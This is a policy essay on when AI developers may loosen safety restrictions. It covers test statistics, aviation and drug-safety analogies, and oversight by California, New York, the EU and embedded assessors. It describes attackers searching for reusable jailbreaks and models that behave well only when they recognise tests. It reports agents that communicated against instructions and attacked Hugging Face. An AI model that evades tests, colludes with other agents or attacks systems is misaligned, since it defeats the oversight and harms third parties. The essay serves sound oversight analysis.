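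The developer also has to multiply the rate by the number of uses it applies to. If all 30,000 tests were attempts to get help with an attack, the rate applies only to such attempts, not to ordinary conversations. Suppose one use in 100,000 is a real attempt of this kind, or 1,000 a day. The same bound then allows up to one success every ten days. That would be tolerable if each success produced only an insult, but not if it gave real help with a biological weapon.

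### Why real tests prove less

The calculation assumes that every test provides new information. Developers often produce large test sets by rewording a smaller number of prompts. If 30,000 tests consist of 300 tricks, each in 100 wordings, and the wording hardly ever changes the result, the developer has in effect run 300 tests. The bound is then 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

A second difficulty is that attackers do not choose their requests at random. If 1 request in 10,000 gets through, a program that tries 10,000 different requests has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker can then reuse that request and share it, and the safeguard may fail nearly every time for anyone who uses it.

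Clymer and colleagues partly solve this by measuring how long skilled people take to get past the safeguards, which is closer to a real attack than testing with a fixed list of questions. They also want testing to continue after release, when more people will be looking for weaknesses. The hypothetical developer in their example pays people to report methods that get past the safeguards, and buys such methods on black markets when the price falls to what an amateur might pay.

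A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those regardless of what it would do in real use. Only 3,000 of the 30,000 tests then count, and the bound rises to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no evidence about real use. OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to track whether models recognise tests, but researchers can count only the cases they detect.

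A developer can allow for these problems by running more tests if the risk is a minor fault. For a catastrophe, that would take far more clean and independent tests than anyone is likely to run, so the developer has to rely more on an explanation of why the harm cannot easily happen, and on several safeguards that would all have to fail before it could.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

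Regulators in other industries have had to decide when to lift a restriction on a dangerous product. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two of the aircraft crashed. The accidents, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, were both linked to a faulty flight-control system called MCAS. The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020. *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020) called the grounding the longest of a jetliner in US history.

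When the FAA lifted its grounding order for the Boeing 737 MAX, it issued a directive the same day requiring airlines to correct the unsafe condition before returning any aircraft to service, according to its *737 MAX Timeline* (2020). The magazine Flying lists the requirements as software updates, maintenance and new pilot training. The FAA also had to approve each American airline's revised training programme, according to AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020).

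Passengers therefore returned to the aircraft gradually. Law360's *Aviation Watch* reported that American Airlines began flying it between New York and Miami on 29 December 2020, and that United planned to follow in February and Southwest in March.

The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) accepted a different repair on foreign aircraft entering American airspace if it was at least as safe as the new design. AI developers could use the same test when they replace one safeguard with another.

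Steve Dickson, who led the FAA, said he had "100 percent confidence" in the aircraft. Relatives of the victims and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader criticised the review and alleged that the agency was too close to Boeing. Dickson's confidence was no easier to measure than OpenAI's in September 2026, but it was accompanied by a public list of what airlines had to do before anyone flew.

### How an American drug-safety programme ended

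Clozapine treats severe schizophrenia in people whom other medicines have not helped. It can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of certain white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections. In the United States, doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol in a safety programme, and pharmacies could not supply the drug until the programme had received the patient's blood-test results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, removed this programme on 13 June 2025.

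The risk remained. FDA (2025) reported that it is greatest in the first 18 weeks and never reaches zero. The agency also examined whether health professionals understood the risk better than in 1989, when it first approved the drug, and to what extent they carried out the blood tests. It concluded that far more doctors now understood the danger, and that the warnings on the drug were enough without a compulsory programme.

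The evidence on clozapine covered 20 years and several kinds of health system. FDA's *Information on Clozapine* shows that the agency had already stopped enforcing some of the programme's rules when it announced its re-evaluation in September 2023, and that it paid for a study of how patients fared. In November 2024, two advisory committees voted 14 to 1 to end the programme, according to MedPath. Members generally agreed that the blood tests should continue but thought the reporting was no longer necessary. Patients and carers told the hearing that the programme sometimes kept people from getting the drug.

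The FDA stopped making regular blood tests compulsory but still advises them. It also kept its most prominent warning on the packaging and added a guide for patients. The weak point is that doctors may stop ordering the tests now that they are optional. The FDA studied how consistently doctors had ordered them, but its announcement includes no figure, and results from years when the tests were compulsory cannot fully show what doctors will do without the requirement.

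### Where the comparisons fail

The FAA knew which system to repair, but AI developers often don't know why a model misbehaved. In 2026, Anthropic restarted most of its paused work before it had finished investigating the cause. A developer that doesn't know the cause can't be sure it has removed it, so it has to depend more on isolation and monitoring.

Clozapine is also the same substance it was in 1989, so old evidence about it is still useful. AI developers replace their models every few months, so none will have 20 years of data about one model.

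Hackers adapt to the safeguards against them, unlike flight-control faults or blood disorders. An aircraft repair that works will normally keep working, but a filter can become useless overnight if someone publishes a way around it. Most victims of a cyberattack would also have had no say in whether a company loosened its model's restrictions, whereas a patient who takes clozapine accepts a danger in return for treatment.

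Both American decisions also came from a regulator that does not sell the product and could have refused. AI developers mostly make such decisions themselves, so the same documents from them would deserve less trust.

These differences mostly mean that AI developers will have weaker evidence than the FAA or the FDA had. They can still follow the same steps as the agencies, which each examined the original danger, set out what would protect people instead, and left some safeguards in place.

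### Five conditions for lifting a safeguard

A developer should write down the conditions for lifting a restriction before it sees the evidence, preferably when it imposes the restriction. Otherwise it can decide that whatever results it has are good enough. If OpenAI had set a 1% error limit beforehand for ChatGPT's age prediction, a system that misclassified about 12% of minors would clearly have failed.

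Evidence for lifting a safeguard should concern the danger that led to it. The repairs to the 737 MAX, for example, dealt with the system linked to the crashes. But Microsoft's reasons for allowing longer Bing chats and OpenAI's evidence for allowing erotica in ChatGPT mostly did not concern the dangers that had led to those restrictions.

A developer that plans to replace one safeguard with another should test the new one with the old one switched off. Suppose an old filter catches 95% of harmful requests and a new one catches 60%. If they make independent mistakes, they catch 98% together. But once the developer removes the old filter, the share of harmful requests that gets through rises from 2% to 40%.

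The developer should also lift the restriction in stages, so that a mistake affects fewer people. If a change causes one failure in 1,000 uses, a trial with 30,000 uses will produce about 30 failures, while a release to a service with 100 million daily uses will produce about 100,000 a day. Trials also provide evidence from real use, where the model is less likely to behave as if it were being tested. They are much less useful for harms that take months to appear, and they do not allow the developer to recall published weights.

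Finally, the developer should say what would make it restore the restriction. It needs to act before the risk reaches the limit, because changes take time. In the example from Clymer and colleagues, the developer needs up to a month to respond, so it estimates how high the risk could rise within a month. Suppose the limit is 10 and the risk could rise by 3 in that time. An estimate of 6 is acceptable, since the risk would reach 9 at most. If the estimate is 8, the developer should act immediately, because the risk could reach 11.

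Microsoft could have met all five conditions with Bing Chat, and it already had most of the tools it needed. In February 2023, it could have announced that it would raise the limit from five turns to ten if hostile or disturbing replies occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the longer chats. It could have tested this on 30,000 varied, simulated conversations, with the five-turn cap off and its other safeguards running. If none went wrong, it could have opened the longer chats to a small group of users and reviewed the first 100,000 conversations. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, about 10 of these would go wrong, and the chance of 20 or more would be below 1%. Microsoft could therefore have promised to restore the old limit if 20 did. These numbers are invented, and a company might reasonably choose others.

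### Whether fixed criteria age badly

AI changes so quickly that a condition for lifting a safeguard may be out of date within months. Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, stopped being useful once its models could pass most of them. A fixed test also gives developers a target to train for. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into hard standards, because safety cases are supposed to change with the system and its circumstances.

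The best reply is to keep the required level of safety constant and let the test change. A developer can still promise that fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts will succeed while it adds new kinds of attack to its tests and replaces any test that becomes too easy with a harder one.

Sometimes a developer will need to change the promise, for instance because it covers the wrong danger. It could then apply a tighter condition at once but a looser one only to the next decision. It could also report the result under both versions. If Anthropic had reported both results when it narrowed its security standard in May 2025, outsiders would have known whether it met the older version.

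This reply does not work where nobody knows how to measure the danger, as may be true of a model that hides its intentions. A developer can then only keep the restriction, or lift it and admit that it is relying on judgement. Keeping it is usually right when the possible harm is catastrophic, but this has drawbacks, and restrictions can outlast their purpose. The FDA re-examined its clozapine safety programme partly because it regularly reviews all such programmes. AI developers could similarly set a review date for each restriction and publish their reasons whether they keep it or lift it.

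## Who outside the company can check the decision

A developer that sets its conditions in advance and publishes its reasons for lifting a safeguard can still be wrong about the evidence, so someone outside the company needs to check. California now requires the largest developers to explain changes to their safety frameworks, and New York will from January 2027. The European Union expects the same of companies that sign its code of practice. In November 2026, OpenAI began a trial in which outside researchers work inside the company. Most of these checks help outsiders learn about a loosening but don't let them prevent it.

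### California's 30-day rule

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define that phrase, so each company is the first to decide which changes count.

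The state cannot refuse a change, and the law sets no standard for a good justification. A company could weaken a safeguard and wait 30 days to explain why.

California can fine a company for breaking its own framework or for making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. OpenAI, which reportedly has revenue of over $40 billion a year, takes in that much in about 13 minutes. Being caught misleading the public would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

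The law also covers only catastrophes, such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage. It would not have covered Microsoft's cap on Bing chats, the flattering GPT-4o update or ChatGPT's ban on erotica.

Even for catastrophic risks, a company may be able to loosen an important rule without having to explain the change to California. OpenAI has two frameworks, and the one it names as its framework under the Californian law is the Frontier Governance Framework. The better-known Preparedness Framework contains the rule that OpenAI must halt development of a model at the Critical level. If OpenAI deleted that rule and left the Frontier Governance Framework unchanged, it could argue that the 30-day duty did not apply. The state might reply that the Frontier Governance Framework relies on the Preparedness Framework for decisions about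 release. The ban on misleading statements is harder to avoid, because it covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk.

A developer can also lift a restriction without rewriting its framework, as OpenAI did when it restarted training in August and October 2026. SB 53 requires a company to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarize the company's risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part. Weakening a filter on an unchanged model might not require a report. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public has no right to see these.

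The protection for employees may therefore be the most useful part of the law for catching a developer that loosens its restrictions without announcing it. If employees who work on safety risks tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, the developer may not punish them for it. Those employees could know about a change on the day it happens. Legislators had planned to require independent audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

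### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like California's law, the text published by the New York State Senate requires developers to write, follow and publish a framework. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, says developers will have 30 days to post and explain material changes to it. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

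New York differs mainly in creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. The office can make rules, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that it will share enforcement with the state's Attorney General. A large developer will be able to develop or run a frontier model in New York only if it has filed a current disclosure and paid its share of the office's costs. This resembles a licence, but PolicyRisk's summary of the disclosure lists owners, addresses and contacts, not safeguards. The office could act against a company that failed to file, but it apparently could not stop a company that had filed from weakening a filter.

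New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. But the final act leaves out both outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs must record how and why it changes its safety framework and, within five business days, give the new version to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The company also sends the office a report on each model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it also writes down foreseeable conditions that would invalidate such a justification. If OpenAI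 does this well, a regulator will be able to tell from the document, in advance, when the company ought to restore a safeguard.

The European Commission cannot veto a new framework before it takes effect, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times California's maximum for a single violation. It is less clear how far these powers apply to models that a company trains and uses only internally.

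### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Regulators mostly depend on what a company writes down, but embedded assessors work on its premises and can examine some of the underlying evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

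In September 2026, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI named the four organisations in its trial.

| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
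| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures its own tests missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

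*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts and safety-case documents. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This is useful because readers can learn from a refusal where the evidence is thin.

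Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. This would discourage employees who think OpenAI removed a safeguard too early from contacting Apollo. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

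OpenAI sees Apollo's reports before publication and can ask for the removal of confidential information. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms in which Apollo says that OpenAI cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

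Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because decisions to restart training or give staff access to a model again usually concern unreleased models. OpenAI's board committee on safety and security, which has authority over management, will receive the full report, but the public will not see those results.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding that the company restarted a training run on weak evidence.

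Transluce can take a dispute to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board committee, or straight to the committee. All of these are part of OpenAI or the foundation that oversees it, so nobody independent of both parties settles the dispute.

OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and approves the people Transluce sends. Goodfire's independence is less clear. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Declining that much money is some evidence of independence, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, so its work may make models safer without giving outsiders much of a check on OpenAI.

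Mowshowitz reasonably concludes that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but that the trial still falls well short of Altman's promise.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

An earlier investigation gives some idea of what an assessor can say in public. In July and August 2026, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how its models had behaved. They described the result in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

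METR found that about 1,200 AI agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) notes that people had previously believed only one or two agents were responsible. Encouragingly, OpenAI let METR publish a finding that made the company look considerably worse.

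The three investigators had six days to review about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, or about 72 per person per day. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The original plan was for two days on site, but when the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

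OpenAI gave its own account in the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on the same day. It argued that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe, and it set out plans for better security and monitoring. METR had not seen this report beforehand or checked its claims. Neither organisation tested the other's claims in these documents, so they show only that an assessor can publish embarrassing facts. METR's review of Anthropic's February Risk Report is a better example of open disagreement, because METR rejected much of the company's argument.

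OpenAI also did not ask METR to judge whether the new safeguards were good enough, which is the most important question when lifting a restriction. OpenAI set the scope of the review, which excluded its planned fixes, its own investigation and earlier incidents during training. METR spent weeks learning how the models had misbehaved, and OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run two days after METR's report came out.

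METR has since asked for more access in future investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. With that access, an assessor could draw some conclusions about what caused an incident as well as what happened.

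### Government testers

Government testing bodies often see models before release, but the public may hear about their results only from the developer. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that the American and British institutes had worked with it on testing, and that outside assessors had received early and near-final versions of its o3 model. It reported their findings in its own safety documents "where possible and relevant", so it chose at least part of what readers learned.

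The same problem arose with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when the public had to rely on Anthropic's short summary of what the American testers thought of the model's safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown more independence, for instance by disclosing an incident in its own testing that August. The American system set up under the June 2026 executive order relies on a classified test, so the public is unlikely to see the detailed results.

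### Four points of comparison

| Check | Access | Independence | Power to stop a decision | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Company documents, confidential summaries and whistleblowers | State officials | None under SB 53, only fines afterwards | The company publishes, with redactions |
| New York, from 2027 | Company documents and filings | State officials, whose office developers pay for | Apparently only over missing filings or fees | The company publishes, with redactions |
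| European Commission | Can demand documents and evaluate models | Public officials | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | Companies publish a summary; the AI Office gets the full framework |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Selected models, records and, for some, staff | OpenAI controls access; terms differ by assessor | None | Their own reports, after OpenAI's redactions |
| METR on Hugging Face | About 1,300 transcripts and six days on site | No fee, but free computing; OpenAI set the scope | None | Its own report, after OpenAI's redactions |
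| Government testers | Models that developers share | No product to sell, but open to political pressure | Usually none themselves, though governments have other powers | Varies; often through the developer |

The checks would work better together, because the people with the closest view of OpenAI's work cannot stop anything, and the Commission, which can stop a model, has to know what to ask for. For example, if Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed deception, the Commission could demand the underlying records, provided that Transluce was free to report the problem.

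Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded assessment may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. A developer could give the findings more influence without giving assessors a veto. For instance, OpenAI could promise not to lift a safeguard until its board committee had published a response to any written objection from an assessor.

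### Secrecy, delay, cost and capture

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence secret. A full account of how a filter works would help people get past it, and details of training would help competitors. But these are mainly reasons not to publish everything, and an assessor or regulator can still read the unpublished evidence. SB 53 already requires companies to describe the kind of information they redact and why, as far as they safely can, and to keep the unredacted version for five years.

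Delay is a harder problem. Apollo's assessment will take four months, while OpenAI's September training pause lasted 11 days. An assessor who started when the pause began could not have finished a serious review before it ended. An assessor already inside the company could have read the restart plan as staff wrote it, which is a strong argument for embedding assessors permanently instead of inviting them after an accident. Only decisions to loosen a restriction would have to wait for a review, and the old protection would stay in place until then. The wait can still harm defenders who need the model.

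An outside review costs little for a large developer. METR used roughly $400,000 of free computing on the Hugging Face investigation, a fraction of the outside estimates for OpenAI's own. But few groups are qualified to do these reviews, and requiring one for every loosened safeguard would soon overload them. METR is already examining OpenAI's largest training run after reviewing several of Anthropic's reports. It would be better to reserve full reviews for safeguards against catastrophic harm.

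Capture, in which an assessor becomes too close to the company it examines, is the most serious of these objections. OpenAI decides whom to invite, what they see and whether they come back. METR acknowledged that it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that during the investigation it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It said this worry affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. Refusing payment doesn't solve this, because access matters more to such a group than a fee.

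Using several assessors helps a little, since a company would find it awkward to drop all of them. Publishing the terms of each assessment helps more, because readers can see what the assessor was not allowed to examine. But the pressure on assessors will remain as long as the developer decides who gets access. A law could remove much of it by giving qualified assessors a right of access and letting someone other than the developer choose them.

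OpenAI says it wants rules of this general kind. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) acknowledged that leading developers "largely set their own rules" on the most serious risks and called for a federal requirement for independent assessments. Lehane also endorsed two bills that California's legislature had passed, one to designate qualified assessors and one to set standards of independence for AI auditors. As Lehane describes them, the bills would help determine who is qualified to assess a developer, but neither would require a developer to give an assessor access.
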